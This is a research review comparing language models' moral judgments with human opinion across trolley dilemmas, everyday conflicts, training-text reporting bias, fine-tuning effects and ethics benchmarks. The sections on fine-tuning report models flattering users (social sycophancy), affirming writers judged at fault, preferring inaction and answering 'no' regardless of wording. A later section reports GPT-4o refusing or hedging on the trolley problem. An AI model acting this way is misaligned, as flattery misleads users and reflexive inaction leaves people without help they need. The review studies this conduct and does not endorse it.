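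*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* includes a trolley case in which bilingual Persian and English speakers could push a man, flip a switch or do nothing. About 27% chose to push, 34% to flip the switch and 39% to do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch. Five lives were at risk, as in other trolley cases, but no single answer could have matched more than about 39% of these people.

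### Clear and ambiguous dilemmas

Scherrer and colleagues' 2023 collection of dilemmas, MoralChoice, allows clear and ambiguous cases to be compared in the same format. Each scenario offers two actions. One action is plainly better in the clear half of the scenarios, while both have serious drawbacks in the ambiguous half. In one ambiguous scenario, the choice is whether to kill a gang leader when that is the only way to save the gang's hostages.

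In the clear scenarios, models generally chose the action that people prefer, although some smaller models were uncertain. The Decoder reported that most models were uncertain in the ambiguous scenarios, but that GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had clear preferences and largely agreed with one another.

This result does not measure how accurately the models match human opinion, which would require human answers to the same scenarios. If people are divided over whether to kill the gang leader, a model that gives each answer half the time matches them better than one that always gives the same answer. The uncertain models may therefore have been closer to human opinion on the ambiguous half of the scenarios than GPT-4 was, even though they seemed less capable.

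Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, collected some. They also tested 22 newer and older models on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios, each of which pits a moral rule such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law" against some benefit of breaking it. Nineteen of the models had a less than 50% probability of breaking the rule in at least half of the scenarios. For most companies, newer models favored the rule more strongly than older ones, so models now mostly give definite answers where those of 2023 were uncertain.

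The researchers surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. They sorted human and model answers into three categories, according to whether the chance of breaking the rule was above 60%, below 40% or in between. GPT-4o mini's answers fell into the same category as people's on 65% of the scenarios, DeepSeek-V3's on 60%, Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 50% and Llama 3.1 70B's on 45%. Each scenario accounts for 5 percentage points, so the order of the models means little. But none of these figures is close to the near-perfect correlations on scenarios that mix obvious good deeds with obvious wrongs.

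### Changing the context of a dilemma

Sauter and Schirmer mainly wanted to find out what makes people and models change their answers. They wrote up to three new versions of each scenario. One spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, for example by adding that it would "prevent greater loss of life". Another described the victims' suffering vividly. The third replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding, so that the hostages became "your family".

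All three changes made nearly every model more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefit had the largest effect on most models but the smallest on people, whose answers shifted by 8.3 points. People's answers shifted by 10.5 points when the suffering was vivid and by 12.2 points when the people at risk were close to them.

The differences between the human figures are small for a survey of this size, so their order is tentative. The order suggests that closeness, which often distinguishes everyday quarrels from trolley cases, affects people's judgments at least as much as an explicit reminder of the consequences. The reminder changed only how prominent the outcomes were, so the stakes stayed the same.

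Models that agreed with people about the original scenarios did not necessarily react to changes as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people on half of the original scenarios, but its shifts had a correlation of only 0.09 with theirs when the people at risk became family. OpenHermes, a small Mistral-based model, matched people on just 35% of the original scenarios, but its shifts had a correlation of 0.61 with theirs when the suffering was vivid, higher than most models' did. With 20 scenarios, correlations below about 0.45 could easily arise by chance, so only the highest ones are good evidence of a shared reaction.

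Tests based on single scenarios can miss disagreements between models and people. A model may give the usual human answer when a question involves a stranger but an unusual one when it involves a brother, and an average over scenarios about strangers would not show the difference.

### Making an offence more serious

The most direct way to study stakes is to vary how harmful the same act is. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) does this with the decision to report a crime. It uses three kinds of crime, each at four levels of severity. The mildest fraud is padding a travel expense by $20, and the worst is padding a budget by $20,000. The mildest assault is a shove in a hallway, and the worst puts the victim in hospital with broken bones. The offender is a stranger to the witness, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative.

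The researchers asked six models three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the offence, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. On all three questions, the models favoured reporting more often as the offence became more serious and less often as the offender became closer to the witness.

The models nearly always favoured reporting when asked what is right, but predicted it in only about half of the cases when asked what people do. Their predictions also changed much more with severity and closeness. When asked what they themselves would do, the models gave answers closer to their judgments of what is right. A researcher who asked only what is right might conclude that family ties barely affect the models' answers, although those ties do affect their predictions of what people do.

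These results describe the models' reactions and do not establish whether models agree with people more as stakes rise. The only human answers came from a pilot in which four members of the research team judged whether each of 80 cases should be reported. The researchers used those answers to check the models' predictions of whether people would report each case, which is a different question. Someone can believe that a cousin's expenses fraud should be reported and still expect most people to keep quiet.

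The pilot is another example of two measures giving different results. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rank correlation with the annotators' decisions, 0.98, but also the largest mean absolute error, 0.39. o3-mini had a slightly lower correlation, 0.95, but an error of only 0.16. Claude ordered the cases almost exactly as the annotators did, but its rate of reporting was much farther from theirs than o3-mini's was.

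### Stakes at the same level of consensus

Severity and consensus probably change together in a study of this kind. People may well disagree about whether to report a colleague for a $20 fraud, but few would defend staying silent about a $20,000 one. If a model matched people better on the larger fraud, the reason could be that people agree more with each other about it.

None of these studies compares models with people on cases with different stakes but the same level of consensus. Chen and colleagues recorded both stakes and consensus for their Reddit disputes, but they were studying how people respond to majority opinion and did not compare models' verdicts with people's at each level of stakes.

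So far, there is stronger evidence that the gap comes from human disagreement than that it comes from stakes. Models match people better on one-sided cases than on divisive ones, both in everyday disputes and in choices about who receives a kidney. Part of that difference arises because the models give nearly uniform answers while the public is divided, but in the kidney cases the models also often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. There is no comparable evidence that raising the stakes, with consensus unchanged, brings a model's judgments closer to people's.

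## What training text says about dramatic and ordinary situations

If models did agree with people more on dramatic dilemmas, one explanation would be that people write about such dilemmas so much. This salience argument has three premises: people discuss dramatic cases far more often than the cases occur, models learn the usual answers from these discussions, and the norms of ordinary life mostly go unwritten because everyone already knows them. If they hold, a model's training text would contain a great many arguments about trolley problems and very little about whether to hold an elevator for a neighbour.

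### How often dramatic cases appear

People discuss trolley cases more often than such cases occur. But the salience argument depends on how much training text concerns dramatic cases compared with ordinary ones, and nobody appears to have published that comparison for any training corpus.

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that counts how often any phrase occurs in several open collections of training text, including Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4. One machine can index 1.4 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) in about two days, and anyone can search the results on a public website. Counting occurrences of "trolley problem" would therefore be easy.

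Ordinary situations would be much harder to count than dramatic ones because they have no names. Most people who discuss the trolley problem call it that, but there are hundreds of ways to write that a guest stayed too long. A comparison of phrase counts would miss most descriptions of ordinary situations and make dramatic cases look more dominant than they are.

Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, measured how often people talk about morality. In a survey, 581 Americans estimated on average that 21.5% of their conversations touched on it. Another 542 people carried a phone app that recorded short snippets of sound throughout the day, but trained coders found moral content in only 4.7% of the 50,961 transcribed snippets. A program trained on hand-labelled examples found it in 2.2% of 111,886 private Facebook posts.

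The coders looked for five kinds of concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and for general words such as "right" and "wrong". They interpreted these categories broadly, even counting "Ew. That looks disgusting." The people recorded included volunteers for a meditation study, breast cancer patients and their partners, and people who had recently separated from a spouse, so they were not typical Americans.

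These figures fit the idea that people usually follow everyday norms without mentioning them. They don't show that dramatic cases get more attention, because the researchers did not sort moral talk by how much was at stake. Private conversations are also a poor guide to the public text that models learn from. Atari and colleagues note that social media posts with moral words are more likely to go viral, so moral content may be more common in public writing. Even a small share of a large corpus can be a lot of text, since 2.2% of a trillion words is 22 billion.

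### What people leave out

The premise that ordinary norms go unwritten depends on reporting bias, the tendency of text to mention the unusual and omit the obvious. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, demonstrated it in 2013 using phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text:

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
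| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

A program that used these counts to estimate how often things happen would rate murder as about four times as common as breathing. The web text also mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles in the United States crashed about 650 times as often per mile as planes.

Gordon and Van Durme say the bias arises because people leave out what their audience already knows and prefer to write about what will interest others. For example, someone describing a stranger would rarely mention that he had two legs, but might mention it if he had only one.

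The phrase "was late" is about 15 times as common in text as "was on time", so a model that learned only frequencies would predict that most people are late. The counts reflect reporting bias, since people usually mention lateness because it caused trouble or broke an expectation. The same sentences therefore also indicate that people are supposed to be on time. Whether lateness is appropriate depends on this everyday norm, which text can convey even when it misrepresents the frequency.

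Gordon and Van Durme list several ways that text reveals what usually goes unsaid. For example, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Similarly, "she left without saying goodbye" implies that guests normally say goodbye.

People also state ordinary norms outright to those who have not learned them yet. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, a study of conversations between children and their caretakers, notes that parents often tell children that something is dirty. Etiquette guides and advice for newcomers to a country spell out ordinary norms for adults.

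Some norms may still be missing from text. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people leave out even unusual facts if they are trivial enough, such as a scratch on someone's arm. People might likewise seldom write about a breach that annoys them only for a moment, such as someone standing slightly too close in a queue.

### Whether models inherit the bias

Early language models inherited some of this reporting bias. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared how often various events happen to people with the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave those events. The models gave some weight to actions that text seldom mentions. Overall, though, their scores were further from the real frequencies than simple phrase counts were, mainly because the models overestimated the frequency of rare events such as dying. BERT's most likely verb after "The person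 is" was "killed". Given a prompt about a man turning on a faucet, GPT-2 produced one continuation in which his blood sprayed everywhere.

Later tests used the colours of objects. People seldom mention a colour when it is obvious, and "green banana" is more common in Google Books than "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that colour descriptions in text matched people's answers less well for objects with one typical colour than for objects with several.

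Larger models mostly overcame this problem. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the colour of 198 objects that typically have only one. Picking the colour that most often came before the object's name in Google Books gave the right answer 44% of the time, and the small models they tested did no better. Given five examples, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 82% and the largest version of PaLM 81%. As PaLM grew, its answers became more like people's and less like the phrase counts. Longer passages in the training text may have given the colour in ways that counts of two- or three-word phrases miss.

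More data and larger models may not make up for every detail that training text leaves out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) studied models that learn from images and captions, and found that adding data or enlarging the models did not improve the kinds of reasoning that depend on details captions omit. Asking caption writers to include those details was more promising. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) also gives reporting bias as a reason models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones.

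These results about colours and faucets apply to manners only by analogy. There is more direct evidence in that leading models successfully predict how Americans rate everyday behaviour, so their training text very likely contains a fair amount about everyday social norms.

Reporting bias might explain a narrower failure, which is that models expect onlookers to gossip about or confront a norm-breaker more often than people do. People probably write more about confronting a rude stranger than about ignoring one, because a confrontation makes a better story. Text would then show that the behaviour was rude but exaggerate how often anyone objects. Nobody seems to have tested this hypothesis.

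### Small conflicts in writing

People also write a lot about small conflicts. Nautilus reports that the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole has 24 million members. In one post, a woman asked whether she was wrong to confront her brother for proposing at her graduation dinner after she had asked him not to. Advice columns have printed similar questions for generations, and the plots of many novels depend on a snub or an awkward visit.

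Researchers have turned some of this writing into data. *DailyDilemmas* (2024) started from entries in Social Chemistry, a collection of norms drawn from posts on several Reddit forums. GPT-4 expanded one entry, about eating food you don't like, into a dilemma about a guest who dislikes the dish a friend has served.

Writing about everyday life is selective too. People are more likely to post about a dinner that ended in a quarrel than one that went well, and forums debate a conflict at length when the answer isn't obvious. Training text therefore probably contains a lot about ordinary disputes and much less about ordinary good behaviour. If so, the salience argument is wrong that training text neglects everyday life as a whole.

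### Learned answers and reworded scenarios

Frequent discussion of a case would help a model only if the model learned the usual answer and could tell when it applied. Schröder and colleagues suspected that models match people on published moral scenarios because similar wording is common in their training text. If so, a model should keep giving the familiar answer after a small edit changes the meaning. This is why they reworded the 30 scenarios from Dillion and colleagues' collection, and they measured how far each average rating moved on the scale from −4 to 4:

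| Raters | Average change after rewording |
|---|---|
| People | 2.20 |
| Centaur | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 |

In one scenario, someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". When the wording changed to "to shave him", people's average rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.9 to −3.8. In another, someone finds an expensive briefcase and looks for its owner. When the finder looked for its key instead, people's average fell from 3.4 to −0.5, but GPT-4o-mini's rating stayed near the top of the scale. Across the 30 scenarios, people's average crossed between ethical and unethical eight times, while GPT-4o-mini's rating never crossed.

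Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The fine-tuning made its ratings move only slightly more than the original Llama's in response to the changes.

The results are consistent with models having learned to associate answers with familiar wording. But Schröder and colleagues did not count how often the scenarios, or sentences like them, appear in training text. All the originals came from published studies, so there were no unfamiliar scenarios for comparison. If models also overlooked a changed word in newly written scenarios, the cause would be a general weakness in reading rather than the case's popularity.

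Some small edits did change GPT-4o-mini's ratings. When a character "took" a wounded combatant's hand instead of breaking it, the model's rating moved by 1.35 points, slightly more than people's ratings did. This is hard to explain if the model responded only to how similar the sentences looked.

The published ratings also show no difference between dramatic and everyday scenarios. In seven of the original scenarios, a person's life, body or liberty is at risk. GPT-4o-mini's ratings changed by an average of 0.43 points on those seven and 0.42 on the other 23, while people's changed by 2.4 and 2.1. Seven scenarios are too few to rule out a modest difference, and none is as famous as the trolley problem. All four models are old by late-2026 standards.

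Whether a model should keep its verdict after a scenario is edited depends on what the edit changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a model make surface edits to Reddit disputes and told it not to change relationships, intentions or outcomes. The verdicts rarely changed, and there was no moral reason to change them. A model that ignored small details would do well on this test but badly on Schröder and colleagues' test.

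### What the trolley problem's name brings up

The trolley problem allows a more direct check, because a model that had learned the usual answer should be able to give it from the name alone. In Himmelreich's tests of the Switch version, GPT-4o mostly did not do this. Given only the name, it refused 21% of the time, gave no clear answer 48% of the time, and otherwise split about evenly between yes and no. It almost always said yes when the prompt described the case or asked whether pulling the lever is permissible.

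One possible reason for GPT-4o's reluctance is that people who write about the trolley problem often give arguments on both sides without settling on an answer, so a model trained on their writing could learn the arguments but no verdict. That cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o gave a clear verdict when asked about permissibility. OpenAI's reasoning models answered yes at least 86% of the time under every wording of Switch. On Footbridge, however, a full description raised o3's rate of endorsing the push from 5% to 43%, so o3 was not simply repeating one stock answer.

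### Tracing answers back to training text

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of copying in OLMo-2 32B by searching its public training text for passages that matched the model's 26,382 English answers to moral questions. Only about 3% of the words and word fragments in the answers matched word for word, and correct answers contained no more matching text than incorrect ones. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning and 1% was in its final decisions.

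This is good evidence that OLMo-2 was not reciting its answers, but it does not settle the salience argument's main claim. A model could learn from a thousand differently worded pages that most people would divert the trolley, without copying any of them. A final decision is also too short to contain much of the matching text. And the search limited how many matches it kept, so the true overlap may be higher.

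The most frequently matched pages included a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management, an online debate about utilitarianism and a pastor's blog. Names of ethical theories appeared often in the matching text when the questions were about those theories, but almost never when the questions asked for commonsense judgments. The phrases OLMo-2 used to answer everyday questions therefore did not come mainly from philosophical discussions, although a matching phrase does not prove that a page influenced the answer.

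*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of seven models that had only been pretrained. In all seven, this activity distinguished text about each of five moral concerns from text about social norms, though sometimes only weakly, so models can learn moral distinctions from text before anyone trains them to be assistants. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that models represent a dilemma partly as a combination of the moral concerns involved, but mostly through features specific to that conflict. The paper interprets this to mean that models represent the tension in a dilemma rather than a ready-made verdict. That counts somewhat against the idea that models store answers to dilemmas, although a model could still learn how such tensions are usually resolved.

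### Relating frequency to agreement

If the salience argument is right, models should agree with people more on the types of case that appear more often in their training text. The nearest existing evidence comes from a comparison of languages. Farid and colleagues gave 13 models dilemmas that people had judged in their own languages. The models' answers had an F1 score of 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Most models learn mainly from English text, so the ranking fits the idea that exposure improves agreement.

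But a model that handles Hindi badly will do badly on any Hindi questions, whatever its training text contains about morality. The pattern also did not hold for a set of Chinese questions answered by Chinese annotators, where the models scored highest when the questions had been translated into Russian.

A better test would use one open model and its own training corpus. Researchers could collect human ratings of a few hundred types of case, from trolley dilemmas to pushing into a queue, and train a program to find the documents that discuss each type in any words. They could then estimate

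agreementᵢ = *a* + *b* × log(frequencyᵢ) + *c* × stakesᵢ + *d* × consensusᵢ + errorᵢ,

where *i* is a type of case. The logarithm reflects the assumption that ten extra documents matter more for a rare case than for a famous one. If the salience argument is right, *b* should be clearly positive, and any apparent effect of stakes should shrink once the equation includes frequency. Consensus needs its own term because people may write most about the cases that divide them, which could hide a real benefit of exposure.

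The researchers would also need a separate count of the documents that give the majority's answer. Ten advice columns that tell a guest to eat the fish they were served might raise a model's agreement with people more than a thousand essays that leave the trolley problem unresolved.

Even a strong correlation would leave some doubt, since the cases people write about most may be easier for other reasons. Researchers could remove that doubt by training two small models on the same corpus, with every discussion of trolley cases deleted from one copy. If the model trained without those discussions agreed with people much less on trolley cases but about as much on everything else, exposure to the discussions would be the cause. If it still diverted the trolley as most people do, its answer must have come from other text about harm and saving lives.

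## How fine-tuning changes judgments of small conflicts

When given a post about a quarrel with a sister, a model that has only been pretrained might continue with a furious comment, a sympathetic one, or a new post by someone else. A fine-tuned model replies to the person who wrote the post, and the training that makes its replies helpful and polite can also change its judgment of the quarrel.

### How ratings and written principles could shift a verdict

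Fine-tuning usually begins with sample replies for the model to imitate. If the people who write them are gentle about users' mistakes, the model learns to be gentle too.

Raters then compare pairs of replies to the same message. The developer uses their choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of reply they prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

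Suppose that two replies are alike except that one clears the user and the other blames them. In a standard version of this method, fully successful training would give

new odds of clearing the user = old odds × (rater odds)^(1/β),

where the rater odds are the odds that a rater prefers the reply that clears the user, and β is the weight of the penalty. If raters prefer that reply two times out of three, the rater odds are 2. With β = 0.5, training then multiplies the model's odds by 2² = 4. A model that used to clear the user in half of such cases would now do so in 80% of them. One that used to do so 20% of the time would reach 50%, but one that started at 2% would reach only 7.5%.

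A modest preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model, and it changes verdicts most where the model didn't strongly favor either one. This is one reason to expect larger shifts in small conflicts. When someone asks whether they were rude to their sister, there is often no firm norm to settle the answer, and the person would like to hear that they weren't. People who ask about the trolley problem aren't personally involved in it, so a rater has less reason to find one verdict kinder than the other. The same argument applies to high-stakes conflicts that involve the person asking, such as when a parent asks about their own conduct in a custody dispute.

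Some developers, including Anthropic, also have a model compare replies against written principles, and its choices replace some of the raters' choices. The arithmetic is the same, but the preferences now depend on the principles and how the model interprets them. A principle about avoiding harm, for example, might lead the model to choose advice to wait over advice to act.

### Inaction and the answer "no"

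The most direct evidence that fine-tuning changes moral judgments comes from four studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). The researchers asked GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 either to advise people on a decision or to answer as a person would.

The first study compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 cases. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to report unethical practices (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The other nine were collective action problems, where self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought.

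In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. People also have this preference, which psychologists call omission bias. In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people.

A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model that answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it has given contradictory advice.

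Asking both questions lets researchers separate the two biases. Suppose a model says yes to leaving 20% of the time and yes to staying 50% of the time. It then favours leaving in 20% of its answers to the first question and 50% of its answers to the second, so the wording alone makes a difference of 30 percentage points. Averaged over both wordings, it favours leaving 35% of the time. If people favoured leaving half the time, the model would also have a stronger preference for inaction than they do.

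The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, such as whether to spend time with a partner or with friends. The models again favored inaction and answering "no" more than the 491 human participants did. 404 Media reports that the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

The same biases therefore appeared in both classic and everyday dilemmas. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning distorts judgment only in small conflicts, though the biases may be stronger in one kind of dilemma than in the other.

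Neither bias appears in every model. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that GPT-4o did not tend to answer "no". In Himmelreich's trolley tests, GPT-4o mini tended to answer "yes", and all four OpenAI models nearly always endorsed pulling the lever when the prompt described the case in full.

The preference for inaction may also explain some of the models' apparent altruism. 404 Media reports that in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, such as leaving a job. When it required none, such as staying in a job that helps many people, they chose it 99.25% of the time.

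In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. Both biases were strong in the chatbot version but absent in the version that had only been pretrained and in Centaur, which was fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments.

The comparison is informative because the three versions share the same pretraining. A pretrained model can answer erratically, which might hide a bias, but Centaur was fine-tuned to answer questions like these. Fine-tuning in general therefore does not seem to produce the biases, and the likely cause is the particular training that turns a model into a chatbot. However, the evidence comes from one family of models and does not identify which step of that training was responsible.

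Dolan quotes Maier as saying that people's ratings of replies are not enough to detect such biases. A rater who reads a thoughtful case against leaving the call, for example, doesn't see the equally thoughtful case against staying that the model would have made if the user had asked the opposite question.

### Siding with the user

Ratings could also teach a model social sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's conduct or self-image more than other people would. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They measured the share of replies that affirmed the user's action, counting only replies that explicitly affirmed it or declined to.

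Human replies to 3,027 requests for advice affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the paper reports the models' rate as 48% higher. This appears to mean percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline. The models' average would then be near 87%. The models affirmed the act in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. They also affirmed the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts where r/AmItheAsshole had decided that the writer was at fault.

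The last figure has attracted the most attention, but it is hard to interpret on its own. The human rate for these posts is 0% only because the researchers selected posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A model that chose between the two verdicts at random would affirm about half of those writers without any tendency to flatter them. The requests for advice are better evidence of sycophancy, since the human replies to them could have either affirmed the writer or not.

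Cheng and colleagues then tested how affirmation affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In a third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the affirmed participants' ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

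| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

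The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so they cannot separate the effect of being told one was right from the effect of being told one was wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval anyway. In the 2025 preprint, they explain that they steered the live chats towards relatively low-stakes conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone. The results therefore apply to everyday quarrels and do not show whether affirmation would sway people as much in a more serious dispute.

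Participants also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the same adviser. Training on ratings would amplify this kind of preference. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already made models more appeasing, but they did not train a model to test it. Their participants were judging replies about their own conflicts, real or imagined. Paid raters reading about a stranger's conflict may have a weaker preference for affirming replies.

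### Sycophancy in models from 2026

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested newer models on similar posts. They used each model through both the interface for programmers (the API) and the consumer chatbot that most people use. They scored four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing of the situation, and siding with both parties to the same conflict. The table shows the rate for all four combined.

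| Model | API | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Social sycophancy is therefore still common, and a test through the API can underestimate what ordinary users encounter. The differences between columns also suggest that fine-tuning isn't the only cause. Companies give their consumer chatbots extra instructions, often to make them warmer, and these could change the replies without further training. Klem and Peters could not determine which feature was responsible, but they cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic.

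Three of the four behaviours concern how a reply treats the user more than whom it blames, which may inflate the scores. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that when researchers rewrote human replies to sound more receptive but kept their conclusions, the replies scored higher on common measures of social sycophancy. If a test counts the first half of "I can see why you were upset, but you should apologise" as sycophancy, it will penalise good advice for being tactful.

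Tact is a less plausible explanation when a model sides with both parties to a conflict. To test for this, Klem and Peters used 1,000 conflicts in which the forum had cleared the writer. They gave each model the original post and a version told by the other party, and allowed only the verdicts "You're the Asshole" and "Not the Asshole". In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes a much-needed night out with coworkers. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43% in the consumer chatbot. Tossing a coin for each verdict would clear both in 25% of pairs.

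Clearing both narrators is not necessarily inconsistent, though Klem and Peters treat it that way. A reader who thought that neither the teenager nor the mother had done anything wrong would have to answer "Not the Asshole" twice, because the test had no verdict for blaming neither. The retelling may also leave out or soften whatever made the forum blame the other party. Without people's verdicts on the retold versions, it is unclear how far 43% or 82.3% is above a normal human rate.

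### Harsher on unkindness, milder on disloyalty

Models can also differ from average opinion when the user is not part of the story. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same descriptions for a 2015 study.

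Most of the descriptions come from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into six kinds: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Many involve small breaches. For example, a boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway (care), an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year (loyalty), and a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders (authority).

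The models ranked the kinds of violation roughly as people did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models.

Kirgis found that, for almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. Takemoto found the reverse for the Moral Machine, where larger models came closer to people. The two results seem to support the view that models agree with people more on dramatic dilemmas, although the measures differ and Kirgis judged distance partly from a chart that reduces the ratings to two dimensions. The human ratings were also about a decade old, so newer models may have moved away from them partly because people's opinions had changed.

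Kirgis's results do not contradict those of Strimling and colleagues, because the models were asked for their own judgments of the vignettes, not predictions of average opinion.

Kirgis cautions that the study cannot show where in training the differences arise. Models from the same company tended to resemble one another, which could be due to fine-tuning, but they may also share pretraining data. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. The employee's joke, for instance, may be disloyal because it is candid. A good way to test whether fine-tuning causes the differences would be to compare the same model before and after it, as Cheung and colleagues did with Llama.

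### Departures that developers intend

Developers who train a model for honesty may be content if it judges disloyalty less harshly as a result. Kirgis asks whether perfect agreement with a human baseline should be the goal. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that anyone who wants to correct a model's biases must first decide which human biases, if any, it should have. It suggests judging a bias by how well it works in practice, since people's mental shortcuts often serve them well.

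This reply is persuasive where average opinion is open to criticism. A developer might want a model to treat patients equally regardless of social status even if the public would not, and low agreement would then be a sign of success. Such intended disagreements still belong in the agreement score, but they should not automatically count as errors.

The reply is weaker when the departure depends on something the developer would consider irrelevant. A developer who wanted generous advice would want it whether that meant leaving a job or staying in one, so the jump to 99.25% is hard to explain as a deliberate choice. It would make no sense for a developer to want a model to tell one user not to leave the call and another not to stay on it. Extreme sycophancy also seems unintended, since OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after it proved too flattering.

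The preference for inaction is harder to classify. A developer could reasonably train a chatbot not to recommend something drastic, such as ending a friendship, when it has only one side's account of a quarrel. But doing nothing can also cause harm. If a roommate is in serious trouble, advice to stay on the call leaves the roommate without help, and a chatbot with a general preference for inaction would favor that advice as the safe answer.

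## What ethics benchmarks sample

The choice of test cases could also make models seem better at handling dramatic dilemmas than everyday social situations. Some critics say that ethics benchmarks, the standard sets of cases that researchers use to score models, contain too many trolley problems. If so, researchers would know a lot about how models handle those problems but little about how they handle everyday situations such as arriving late or borrowing a car. Two surveys of the field seem to reach opposite conclusions about this criticism.

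### Counting papers and counting datasets

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Of these, 37 (54%) used artificial dilemmas, 24 (35%) used everyday scenarios staged by researchers, and 14 (20%) used cases from real-world sources. The counts exceed 69 because some papers used more than one kind. Nearly all the papers (96%) relied on a fixed set of cases.

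Artificial dilemmas are the most common kind, but they can involve everyday situations, such as a surprise party, as well as dramatic ones, such as a runaway trolley. A narrower count gives a better indication of how often papers use dramatic dilemmas. Simple cases such as trolley problems appeared in 17 papers (25%), and more complex cases appeared in 53 (77%).

Clausen and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets and found that most descend from three: ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101. Those three draw mainly on Reddit and on crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. The survey describes the descendants as the "vast majority", but its table lists 18 of the 45 datasets as independent, so the share is at most 60%.

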